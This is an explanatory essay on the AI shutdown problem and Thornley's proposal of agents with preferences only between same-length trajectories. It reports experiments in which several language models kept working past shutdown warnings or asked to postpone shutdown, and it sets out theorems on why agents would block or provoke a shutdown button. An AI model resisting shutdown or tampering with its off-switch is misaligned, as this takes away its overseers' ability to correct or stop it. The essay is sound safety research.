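# Shutdownable AI through incomplete preferences over trajectory lengths, and how far it depends on starting conditions

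## The shutdown problem and the idea of having no preference about when to stop

The shutdown problem arises in the design of artificial agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by acting over time. An agent that understands its surroundings well enough to do useful work may also understand that people can switch it off, and that it will achieve less of its goal if they do. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A chess program can't act on this fact, but a more capable agent could copy itself to another server, conceal what it is doing, or persuade its operators not to switch it off.

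Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the problem as a small test case for a larger aim, which was to build systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later split it into three requirements. The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the button;
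3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

The third requirement makes the problem hard, because a program that does nothing meets the other two. The ban on causing the button press is needed because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that prefers to be off might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the same three requirements and gives its model agent two actions for interfering with the shutdown, BLOCK and CAUSE.

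### Shutdown tests on existing models

Several groups have tested what language models working as agents do when shutdown would interrupt a task. David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad considered the most comprehensive available in June 2026. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further questions. With no instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when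 the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda doubted that this behaviour comes from something like a wish to keep running. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), they rebuilt an earlier version of the same environment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. They used a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediately running the command that triggers shutdown as a failure. Gemini complied in 7% of episodes when the prompt did not mention shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt included an instruction to comply. In the remaining 16%, it reasoned about finishing the maths, or at least saving its answers. When the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else, Gemini complied in all 1,000 episodes. Compliance stayed at 100% when the prompt added that a newer model would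 replace Gemini. The same wording removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the environment provides poor evidence of a survival drive. They do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they note that Gemini often identified the scenario as a possible test. A commenter below the post replied that "shutdown would stop me finishing the task" is the very reasoning that originally worried people, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs it for now. The commenter seems right about the shutdown problem, because an agent that does not value its own existence can still resist if shutdown would interrupt its goal. A designer cannot count on having written the clarifying sentence for every situation.

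Newer models do better, though not perfectly. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and let the agent check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% and 3.6% on two benchmarks of software tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that benchmark was 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 0% to 23%. Much of the non-compliance, then, comes from doubt about who is asking. But some agents confirmed the signature and carried on regardless. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished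 fix.

### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

Thornley's answer to the problem is a claim about what an agent should prefer, and it needs a few definitions.

A *trajectory* is a possible sequence of states and actions up to the agent's shutdown. Its *length* is the number of timesteps before shutdown, and never shutting down also counts as a length. Agents are rarely sure what an action will lead to, so they mostly choose between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories, based on the agent's own probabilities.

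Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines "preference" by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition applies regardless of whether the agent feels anything or internally represents one option as better.

There are two ways to lack a preference between options. The familiar one is *indifference*, where any improvement to one option, however small, is enough to make someone prefer it. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills will take either, but if one envelope held a fourth bill, they would take that one every time.

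The other is a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists after some improvement to one option. For example, a customer at an ice cream shop sometimes picks pistachio over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio, but always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. The customer still goes either way when the choice is between pistachio and mint with chips. A customer who was indifferent between pistachio and plain mint would always pick mint with chips over pistachio.

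No assignment of a single utility number *u* to each flavour can represent this customer. Choosing at random between pistachio and mint requires *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint), and choosing at random between pistachio and mint with chips requires *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint with chips), so *u*(mint) = *u*(mint with chips). But the customer reliably chooses mint with chips over mint, which requires *u*(mint with chips) > *u*(mint). An agent's preferences are *incomplete* if it has at least one such gap and *complete* if it has none. If they are complete, every lack of preference is an indifference that a small change will break.

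### Why agents with complete preferences care about the button

The first formal results concern agents that maximise expected utility, and so have complete preferences. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent gets utility from its ordinary goal if the button is not pressed, and a fixed utility for shutting down if it is. They proved that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the button being pressed if this fixed utility is too low, and to get it pressed if the utility is too high.

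An example with invented numbers shows how narrow the range of shutdown payoffs is in which the agent leaves the button alone. Suppose that the ordinary course of action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and that the chance of a press is one half. The agent can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but doing either reduces the unpressed payoff to 9. Call the shutdown payoff *c*. Behaving normally has an expected utility of 5 + 0.5*c*. Obstructing the button has an expected utility of 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is higher than behaving normally when *c* is below 7.75. Provoking a press has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is higher than behaving normally when *c* is above 10.25. The agent leaves the button alone only when *c* is between those values, and both limits approach 10 as the loss from tampering shrinks to zero.

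Even a designer who found the right value would have to keep adjusting it, because the agent's prospects change. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins a lottery has a new reason to stay on. Stuart Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* therefore adds a correction that keeps the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues examined a version of it and found two faults. The corrected agent will not give up anything at all to make the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. It also reasons as if the button will never be pressed, which can give it a reason to rig the button. For example, a coin toss might be worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it assumes the button will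 stay unpressed and so the coin must land heads. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether.

Thornley proved three more general theorems, which cover agents that need not maximise expected utility. In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem assumes some modest conditions: the agent thinks one step ahead, prefers better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and doesn't care about tampering in itself. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably choose to prevent the press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and to cause it if it prefers the pressed outcome.

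This would be harmless if agents seldom had a preference either way. The second theorem concerns how often they do, and it assumes that their preferences are complete. Thornley's example is an agent trained to discover facts. For simplicity, its trajectory can be short or long, it can find between 0 and 5 facts in either, and within each length it prefers more facts to fewer. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between finding 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one. If its preferences are complete, it is indifferent between them, so it must prefer a long trajectory with 3 facts to that short one, and must prefer the short one to a long trajectory with 1. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one. This means it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and it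 has a preference in the other 30 or more. Real agents will have messier preferences, but any agent with complete preferences that discriminates finely among trajectories of equal length will also discriminate among trajectories of different lengths.

The third theorem is that more patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. If an agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next timestep, and is indifferent to an extra timestep with no discoveries, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. This is a problem because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

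An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so one way to look for a solution is to consider dropping each condition in turn. Most are unattractive to give up. An agent that could not think one step ahead, or did not care about its chances, would be useless. Training the agent to be averse to tampering is the natural idea, and Thornley thinks it is worth trying, but it gives little assurance. Tampering has no simple definition, so the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. It might also tamper despite the aversion if the gain were large enough. In 2024 he found no condition that was clearly both possible and helpful to drop, and mentioned completeness as one he was still exploring.

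Completeness has one role in the second theorem, which is to turn every lack of preference into indifference. A small improvement to either option then turns that indifference into a preference. Without completeness, an agent could have all the preferences it needs among lives of equal length and none between lives of different lengths.

### What the agent learns from being asked to stop

Thorstad thinks that these results establish less than they appear to. He objects to the use of the shutdown problem in arguments for existential risk, which concern agents that resist shutdown while on course for a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which picks something up on a walk because it would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference conditional on being told to drop it differs from its preference otherwise. Thorstad says that Thornley's first theorem describes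 only an agent that nobody has asked to stop.

Thorstad therefore adds a request to stop to the model, before the agent's choice, and argues that it has two effects. First, the request is evidence. If people are urgently asking an agent to stop, it should raise its estimate that carrying on will end badly, and many agents would then want to be off. Second, disabling the button after such a request is disobedience. An agent that gives weight to human wishes will not be neutral about that, so one of the theorem's conditions fails. A defender could assume that future agents will be confused about human preferences or unconcerned with them, but Thorstad wants an argument for that assumption, which is much stronger than the claim that agents will not always do what people want. He notes that his dog sometimes disobeys him too, without being a danger to him.

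A defender can answer from the wording of the theorem, though Thornley does not give this answer in the paper. The first theorem applies to whatever beliefs and preferences the agent has at the moment of choice, including those it has just formed on hearing a request. The agent will resist unless the request has reversed its preference. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always have a preference for or against shutting down, so whether it stops depends on what it values. The evidence in a request only sways an agent that would itself count the bad outcome as bad. Thornley's stock example is an agent that has come to care only about paperclips. It learns from the request that people are about to switch it off, but it learns nothing that gives it a reason to let them.

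Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about agents that are unsure of their own goals and look to humans to learn them. In their example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction will carefully study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a human and an AI that share the same goals but each hold private information. It finds that when they play the best joint strategy, giving either of them more information can make the AI defer to the human more often or less often.

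Thorstad is right that the theorems by themselves do not show that agents would defy an urgent warning of catastrophe, and anyone who uses them to show this needs a further argument. The case for designing agents differently does not require so strong a claim, because developers who cannot check what a system values have reason to want one that allows shutdown whatever it values. Test results fit both points fairly well. Biyani and colleagues found that most agents stop when a verified operator asks, but a few continue to finish a task that is nearly done.

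### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's proposal is to train agents to satisfy a condition that he calls *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. The agent has preferences among many trajectories of equal length. Between any two trajectories of different lengths it has none. For the fact-finding agent the pattern looks like this, where ≺ means "is less preferred than":

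| Length of life | Facts discovered |
|---|---|
| Short | 0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ 3 ≺ 4 ≺ 5 |
| Long | 0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ 3 ≺ 4 ≺ 5 |

Under POST, the agent cannot rank any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life, whereas complete preferences forced it to rank at least 30 of them. It still keeps all its preferences within each row.

This gap is more extreme than the one in the ice cream shop. In an earlier blog post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley compares it to having no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, but admits that the comparison breaks down. A modest rise in the clown's pay may leave someone undecided, but a large enough rise will create a preference. Under POST, no improvement is large enough to do so. Given a choice between a short life with no discoveries and a long life with five, the agent picks at random. Thornley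 sees no reason why such gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size, and says this can be tested by trying to train agents to have them.

Such a choice will be rare outside the laboratory, because a capable agent is never certain how long it will run. POST therefore also has a version for lotteries, which allows preferences only between *same-length* lotteries. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ. A lottery with a 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2 is same-length with one that has chances of 90% and 10%, but not with one that is certain to give length 1. A *POST-agent* satisfies both versions of POST. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives Neutrality, the property that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability from one length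 to another. His argument that POST-agents allow shutdown depends on Neutrality.

Thornley first called the plan the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and later renamed it the POST-Agents Proposal. The older blog post now uses the new name and includes a notice that a later account has superseded it.

A POST-agent's preferences determine which of two equally long trajectories it will choose. It has no preference about how long to run, so that depends on other things: what it holds when it starts, what happens if it does nothing, which offers it receives and in what order, how much it would have to give up to resist shutdown, and who can send the shutdown signal. Developers will set some of these conditions, and other people, not all of them friendly, may be able to set the rest. How much does the design depend on conditions that somebody else sets?

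## What an agent does when it has no preference

An agent that prefers A to B will not choose B when A is available. But after the agent rules out every option that it likes less than another available one, several may remain. Its preferences don't determine which of these it chooses, so the choice depends on a separate rule. A POST-agent relies heavily on that rule because it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

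Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have suggested at least four such rules, and a small example shows how they differ. An agent has three options, A, A+ (an improved version of A) and B. It prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. For Thornley's fact-finding agent, A+ might be a short life with five discoveries, A a short life with four, and B a long life with three. The agent then meets one of two traders.

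- **The downgrade case.** The agent starts with A+. The trader offers B in exchange. If the agent accepts, the trader offers A in exchange for B.
- **The upgrade case.** The agent starts with A. The trader offers B in exchange. If the agent accepts, the trader offers A+ in exchange for B.

In both cases, refusing the first offer ends the trading, and the agent can end with A+, A or B. An agent that ranked all three and knew which offers were coming would therefore end with its favourite either way.

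### Choosing at random

Thornley's rule is part of his definition of a preference. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. He does not specify the probabilities, so suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either option. Suppose also that the agent is *memoryless*, meaning that it considers each offer without regard to earlier or later ones.

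In the downgrade case, this agent keeps A+ half the time. Otherwise it takes B, and in half of those cases it then trades B for A. So it ends with A a quarter of the time, although it could have kept A+ by doing nothing. This is a simple money pump. In the upgrade case, the agent keeps A half the time, ends with B a quarter of the time, and ends with A+ a quarter of the time.

An agent that was merely indifferent between A+ and B would avoid the downgrade, because it prefers A+ to A and so would also prefer B to A and refuse the second swap. Danan (2010) makes the general point in *Randomization vs. selection* that choosing at random is harmless when someone is indifferent between the options, but can lead to a money pump when the options are not comparable. Danan's remedy is to select one of the incomparable options deliberately. Thornley can't use this remedy for isolated choices, because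 an agent that reliably selects one of two options has, by his definition, a preference for it.

The figure of one quarter depends on the trader making each offer only once. If the trader can repeat offers and the agent decides afresh each time, the agent will hold A with a probability of about 99.8% after up to ten offers of B and up to ten of A. The loss can also be large, because a POST-agent's gaps have no maximum size. A could be a short life with no discoveries, and a memoryless POST-agent would still trade B for it half the time.

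Thornley does not propose building an agent like this. His definition covers single choices between two options, and he relies on planning to handle sequences of choices.

### Keeping what one already has

Economists more often assume that a person without a preference keeps their current option. In the 1980s Truman Bewley developed a model of people who are too unsure to assign an event a single probability. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) describes the model as keeping the standard axioms of expected utility except completeness, and replacing the single probability distribution with a set of them. A person prefers one option to another only if it does better under every distribution in the set.

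Suppose an investor thinks a venture's chance of success is somewhere between 40% and 70%. A bet on the venture wins $10 if it succeeds and loses $10 if it fails. Its expected value is between −$2 and +$4, so the investor has no preference between having the bet and not having it. Bewley's *inertia assumption* is that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Under this assumption, the investor will not take the bet if they don't have it, or give it away if they do. Hill notes that, ever since Bewley, economists have interpreted incomplete preferences in markets as a reluctance to trade.

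In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) built a theory in which a person's current situation can affect what they choose. Ordinary choice theory is a special case of it.

The same idea entered the discussion of AI agents through John Wentworth's *Why Subagents* (2019). Wentworth describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would swap back and forth as long as swapping had no downside. Wentworth models the agent as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. In the A, A+ and B example, one member might rank the options A+, A, B and the other B, A+, A. Both would approve a move from A to A+. The first would veto any move to B, and the second would veto any move away from B. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of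 options.

Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) gives the simplest form of the rule, which is that the agent accepts a trade if and only if it prefers the new state to the current one. (They also argue that such an agent would gain by committing in advance to more complete preferences.) Under this rule the agent refuses B in both cases, so it keeps A+ in the downgrade case and A in the upgrade case. The trader can never make it worse off, but in the upgrade case the agent misses A+, which was two swaps away.

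The economists' argument for inertia is about the downgrade case. In *Economics without Preferences*, Michael Mandler argues that people who can't compare some of their options put the goals they do have at risk if they choose arbitrarily, and that the most obvious way to avoid this is to stick to the status quo. Economists have usually classed this behaviour as a bias, but Mandler thinks it is rational, so he sees no reason to expect it to fade when people have time to reflect. One well-known form is the endowment effect, where people demand more money to part with an object than they would pay to get it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, builds on this economic work and applies a similar analysis to the endowment effect and to people's tendency to persist with something because of what they have already spent on it.

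Inertia can look irrational to someone who sees only the choices. An inertial agent that holds A picks A over B, and one that holds B picks B over A+. Offered A+ in exchange for A, it takes A+. An observer who read each choice as a preference would conclude that the agent has circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to A+ and A+ to A. But nobody can use this circle to exploit the agent, because it only moves to options it prefers to the one it holds. Mandler's defence therefore works for losses, but it is weaker in the upgrade case, where the same caution makes the agent miss an improvement.

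Thornley doesn't define a lack of preference this way because some sets of options have no obvious status quo. An agent that has just started up and must pick one of two tasks isn't already doing either. A commenter on *Why Subagents* raised the same difficulty, asking what the pizza agent picks when it has no pizza, and how close it must get to the mushroom pizza before it counts as having it. Wentworth replied that the preferences do not settle this, and that the answer depends on the system's internal structure.

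That reply is reasonable for describing a market or a human mind, but an engineer who wants to predict what an agent will do needs the answer. The engineer could follow the spirit of Masatlioglu and Ok and use inertia only where there is a clear status quo. The agent would then need a second rule for all other situations, and someone would have to decide which situations count as having a status quo. For an agent facing shutdown, much would depend on whether "still running" counts as something it already has.

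Thornley and Wentworth also define a lack of preference differently. An inertial agent that holds B will choose B over A+ every time, so under Thornley's definition it prefers B, and that preference reverses when its holdings change. Such an agent would fail a test for random choice.

### Remembering what was given up

The third rule keeps random choice but also takes past choices into account. Thornley's earlier post, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), suggests a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the downgrade case, an agent with this policy can swap A+ for B, but it will then refuse A because it likes A less than the A+ it gave up. It ends with A+ half the time and B half the time.

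The agent can adopt this policy without changing its preferences. Philosophers call the downgrade a *non-forcing* money pump because the agent's preferences never require it to accept a swap.

The post gives a short proof that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can work out what it would choose later. A conflict could arise only if the agent had two options left, the policy forbade one because the agent had given up something better, and the agent liked the other even less. Both options would be worse than what it gave up, by transitivity, so an agent that foresaw this would not have made the first trade.

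An agent without foresight can end up with no option its policy permits. Suppose it swaps A+ for B, and the trader then unexpectedly takes B away and leaves it a choice between A and something worse than A, both of which the policy forbids. The post attributes any loss here to the agent's lack of knowledge, not to a defect in its preferences. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks incomplete preferences are irrational, but a designer can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

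The post also says that the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. That holds for the downgrade case, but the upgrade case depends on what counts as turning an option down. An agent that keeps A has turned down B, but it has never held A+ or been offered it directly. If only direct refusals count, the policy has no effect here, and the agent ends with A half the time, like the memoryless chooser. To avoid this, it has to consider future options as well as past ones.

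### Choosing a whole plan

Under the fourth rule, the agent compares complete plans before its first move. It rules out every plan with a worse outcome than another available plan, then picks any remaining plan and carries it out.

In the downgrade case, the agent can keep A+, take B and keep it, or take B and then A. It rules out the last plan because A is worse than A+. In the upgrade case, it can keep A, take B and keep it, or take B and then A+. It rules out keeping A for the same reason. In both cases, one remaining plan ends in A+ and the other in B, so if the agent picks between them at random, it gets each half the time.

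*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this rule formally, under the name Dynamic Strong Maximality, in answer to the worry that agents of Thornley's kind would waste opportunities. The paper covers several styles of planning. A *resolute* agent picks its plan at the start and keeps to it, even if it would choose differently later. A *naive* agent reconsiders at each step, but the rule forbids it to switch to a plan that was worse than another available earlier. Without uncertainty, neither agent ends up with an outcome worse than one it could have had.

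The article distinguishes two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The first standard is weak. Even the memoryless chooser meets it in the downgrade case, where it accepts A a quarter of the time, because nothing compels it to. Of the four rules, only planning meets the second standard in both cases.

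Some philosophers object that resolute choice is irrational. Johan Gustafsson, for example, argues that someone's preference between two options should not depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that this may be true but matters little for design, which depends on whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it. An agent plainly can, but this gives developers more work, because they need to train it to keep to its plans as well as to choose at random.

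Planning also makes an agent's behaviour harder to interpret. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The two are in different directions, and the mule picks one arbitrarily. Once it is walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Similarly, a planner that has swapped A+ for B will always refuse A, and someone who watched only that step would conclude that it prefers B to A. Thornley's definition therefore has to apply to fresh choices, not to steps in the middle of a plan.

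### Starting state, order and memory

The table gives the probability of each ending, with even odds wherever the agent chooses at random.

| Rule | Downgrade case (starts with A+) | Upgrade case (starts with A) |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless random choice | A+ 50%, B 25%, A 25% | A+ 25%, B 25%, A 50% |
| Keeping what it has | A+ 100% | A 100% |
| Random choice with memory | A+ 50%, B 50% | A+ 25%, B 25%, A 50% |
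| Choosing a whole plan | A+ 50%, B 50% | A+ 50%, B 50% |

Both cases have the same possible endings, so any difference between the columns comes from how somebody arranged the choices. Only the planner's row is the same in both columns. Arrangements and past events can affect an agent in three ways.

An agent depends on its *starting state* if its choice among the same options changes with which one it already holds. In a single choice between A+ and B, an inertial agent keeps whichever it has, so whoever decides what it holds at the start also decides what it ends with. Under the other three rules, the agent is equally likely to end with either, whichever it started with.

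An agent depends on the *order of offers* if the same offers in a different sequence would change the result. The memoryless chooser does, which is why its row differs between the columns. The option it starts with gets 50% because it can settle on that option after one random choice, while the other two split the rest. Holding the option doesn't itself raise the odds, which would be the same if the agent held nothing and had to choose first between A+ and seeing more, and then between B and A. The agent with a memory also depends on order, as its upgrade column shows.

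The order of offers also affects what an inertial agent ends up with, although the table doesn't show it. Suppose the agent starts with nothing and prefers any of the three options to nothing. If the trader offers B and then A+, the agent takes B and keeps it, but if the trader offers A+ first, it keeps A+. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu 2021) studies people who choose this way, going down a list and moving to the next item only if they prefer it to the one they have. The paper works out which patterns of choice this procedure can produce.

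The planner avoids both kinds of dependence in these examples because it compares endings rather than steps. To do this, it must know all the offers in advance. If the later offers come as a surprise, and it still refuses anything worse than what it gave up, its results match those of random choice with memory. It must also choose at random among endings rather than plans. If it gives every acceptable plan an equal chance, someone can make an ending more likely by adding a second route to it.

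An agent depends on *remembered history* if its choice between the same options, with the same offers still to come, varies with what happened before. For example, if an agent with a memory holds B and the trader offers A, it will always refuse if it gave up A+ to get B, but will accept half the time if it never had A+. The planner also depends on remembered history, because it has to remember either its plan or the options it passed over. The memoryless chooser does not, and neither does the inertial agent, whose past affects it only through what it now holds.

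Under these definitions, an agent is protected against a money pump only while its records are intact. If someone erases the memory of having given up A+, the agent will accept A half the time, as a memoryless chooser would. A planner can also be influenced through its beliefs about the future. Suppose it holds A, and a trader falsely promises that A+ will be available to anyone who takes B. The planner then rules out keeping A, and both of its remaining plans begin with taking B, so it takes B every time instead of half the time. If A is a short life and B a long one, the trader has determined how long the agent lives, even though the agent has no preference between the two.

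## Timestep dominance and the argument that such agents allow shutdown

A POST-agent chooses at random between a short life and a long one. If allowing shutdown meant a short life and resisting meant a long one, the agent would resist some of the time, which isn't good enough. Thornley replies that capable agents never face such a clear-cut choice. They choose between lotteries, and every option leaves some chance of every length. For example:

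| Action | Chance of shutdown at timestep 1 | Chance of shutdown at timestep 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | 1% | 99% |
| Allow | 99% | 1% |

Both actions give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, so they are same-length lotteries, and POST lets the agent prefer one to the other. Thornley argues that the agent will always prefer to allow shutdown, as long as resisting means giving something up. The January 2026 version of the paper extends POST to lotteries, derives Neutrality from that, and adds conditions under which a neutral agent never resists. The abstract of the July 2026 revision describes the same argument and extends it to a stronger condition, Neutrality+.

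### Why every length stays possible

Suppose an agent thinks that one action might lead to a life of exactly 100 timesteps and that another action could not. If it takes the other action, it gives that length a probability of zero. An agent that learns by conditioning on its evidence will then calculate

P(length | evidence) = P(length and evidence) / P(evidence).

If an agent gives a trajectory length zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because the probability of the length and the evidence together can't be larger than the probability of the length alone. Thornley imagines God's voice announcing that the agent's life will have length 100, and the agent still giving that length no chance. The agent might also accept a bet in which it loses everything it has if the length is 100 and gains nothing otherwise. Thornley concludes that no competent agent gives any length zero probability.

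This is a good argument about ideal reasoners, but a trained neural network may treat a one-in-a-billion chance as zero. Suppose an agent became certain that cutting a particular cable would make shutdown today impossible. For that agent, cutting the cable and leaving it alone would not be same-length lotteries, so POST would forbid a preference between them, and the agent would cut the cable some of the time. Thornley doesn't discuss this case, but the result follows from the definitions. Developers could make it less likely by keeping several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that no single act seems certain to prevent shutdown.

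If Thornley is right, a deployed agent never faces the choice POST was designed for, between a trajectory that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. Developers would present such choices in training, and the lack of preference the agent learned there would affect how it later chose between lotteries.

### Extending POST to lotteries

The lottery version of POST allows preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers could train for it directly, using the same method as for POST. Thornley also derives the lottery version from POST and three further assumptions about competent agents.

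*Negative Dominance* deals with lotteries that have no lengths in common. Under this principle, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. POST rules out any such preference when the lotteries share no lengths, so the agent has no preference between them.

Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder. Consider an agent that wants to make money for its user. Lottery A is certain to give a short life that earns $3. Lottery B gives a two-thirds chance of a short life that earns $2 and a one-third chance of a long life that earns $5. It seems natural to prefer A, which is better two times out of three and, by the agent's own preferences, never worse. Thornley shows that a preference of this kind leads in a circle. Suppose that there are three equally likely states of the world:

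| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option is better than the one below it in two states. In the remaining state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. But F is better than A in the same way, so an agent that followed this pattern throughout would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to F, and then F to A.

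*Acyclicity* rules out such circles. *Non-Arbitrariness* requires, roughly, that an agent that ranks any partly overlapping lotteries also rank pairs where one option is very probably better and certainly not worse. Together, these conditions imply that the agent ranks no partly overlapping lotteries at all. If "very probably" means more than two-thirds, a longer table gives the same result.

Negative Dominance is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a counterexample about a job offer. The plain package pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The mystery package is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to rank the plain package against either possible outcome of the mystery package. But the mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so anyone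 who values money and holidays at a constant rate has good reason to prefer the plain package. That preference violates Negative Dominance but doesn't seem incompetent.

An agent could treat its lifespan in a similar way. It might be unable to rank lives of one, two and three timesteps, yet still prefer a guaranteed two timesteps to a coin toss between one and three. This weakens Thornley's claim that competent agents will satisfy Negative Dominance by default. The proposal doesn't depend on this claim, but without it developers would have to train the lottery version of POST directly.

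### Refusing to pay for a different length

The next premise, which Thornley calls *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*, is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes prefers not to give anything up to make some of them more likely and others less. He illustrates it with another ice cream shop example. A customer gets a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by the spin of a wheel, and has no preference between any of the flavours on it. The server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of the customer's choice for a dollar, although he can't rule out any of the others. Thornley says that the customer will refuse, and would also refuse if, instead of paying a dollar, they had to accept a blander version of one of the flavours.

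Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. In the first, the shop's customers can pick a flavour or spin the wheel on Mondays, while on Tuesdays they have to spin but can bribe the server to influence the result. It would be strange to spin on Monday, when choosing was free, and then pay to influence the spin on Tuesday. The second reason is training. The user of a coffee-fetching agent won't mind if it picks at random between two identical cups, but will mind if it spends their money bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand one, so training will discourage the bribe.

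The premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow from POST. A counterexample is a committee of the kind Wentworth used to model incomplete preferences, which prefers one option to another only if all its members do. One of its two members wants the longest possible life above everything else, and the other wants the shortest. Both break ties by money earned. They agree about lives of equal length and never agree about lives of different lengths, so the committee satisfies POST. If there are only two possible lengths, it also satisfies the lottery version. But when the committee can pay for a better chance of a long life, one member votes to pay and the other votes against. The committee then has no preference, so by Thornley's definition it pays some of the time.

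Whether a POST-agent resists shutdown therefore depends on why it lacks a preference. An agent that is unconcerned about its lifespan won't give anything up to change it, while an agent with conflicting concerns about its lifespan might. Both would choose at random in a test that offered only a short life or a long one.

In the coffee example, the agent picks a cup at random because its user doesn't care which one it brings. But users often do care how long an agent runs, and a POST-agent chooses between trajectory lengths at random only because its developers rewarded it for doing so. What an agent learns about bribing baristas may therefore not carry over to shutdown. It is safer to train the agent directly against shifting the probability of shutdown from one time to another, as Thornley proposed in 2024, by reducing its reward whenever it gives something up to do so.

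### Neutrality and Timestep Dominance

Neutrality compares lotteries one length at a time. To consider a lottery *conditional on* a length, take only the outcomes of that length and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1. As Thornley defines it, Neutrality says that an agent will always choose lottery X over lottery Y if:

1. X and Y are same-length lotteries;
2. conditional on at least one possible length, the agent prefers X to Y;
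3. conditional on every possible length, the agent either prefers X or is indifferent.

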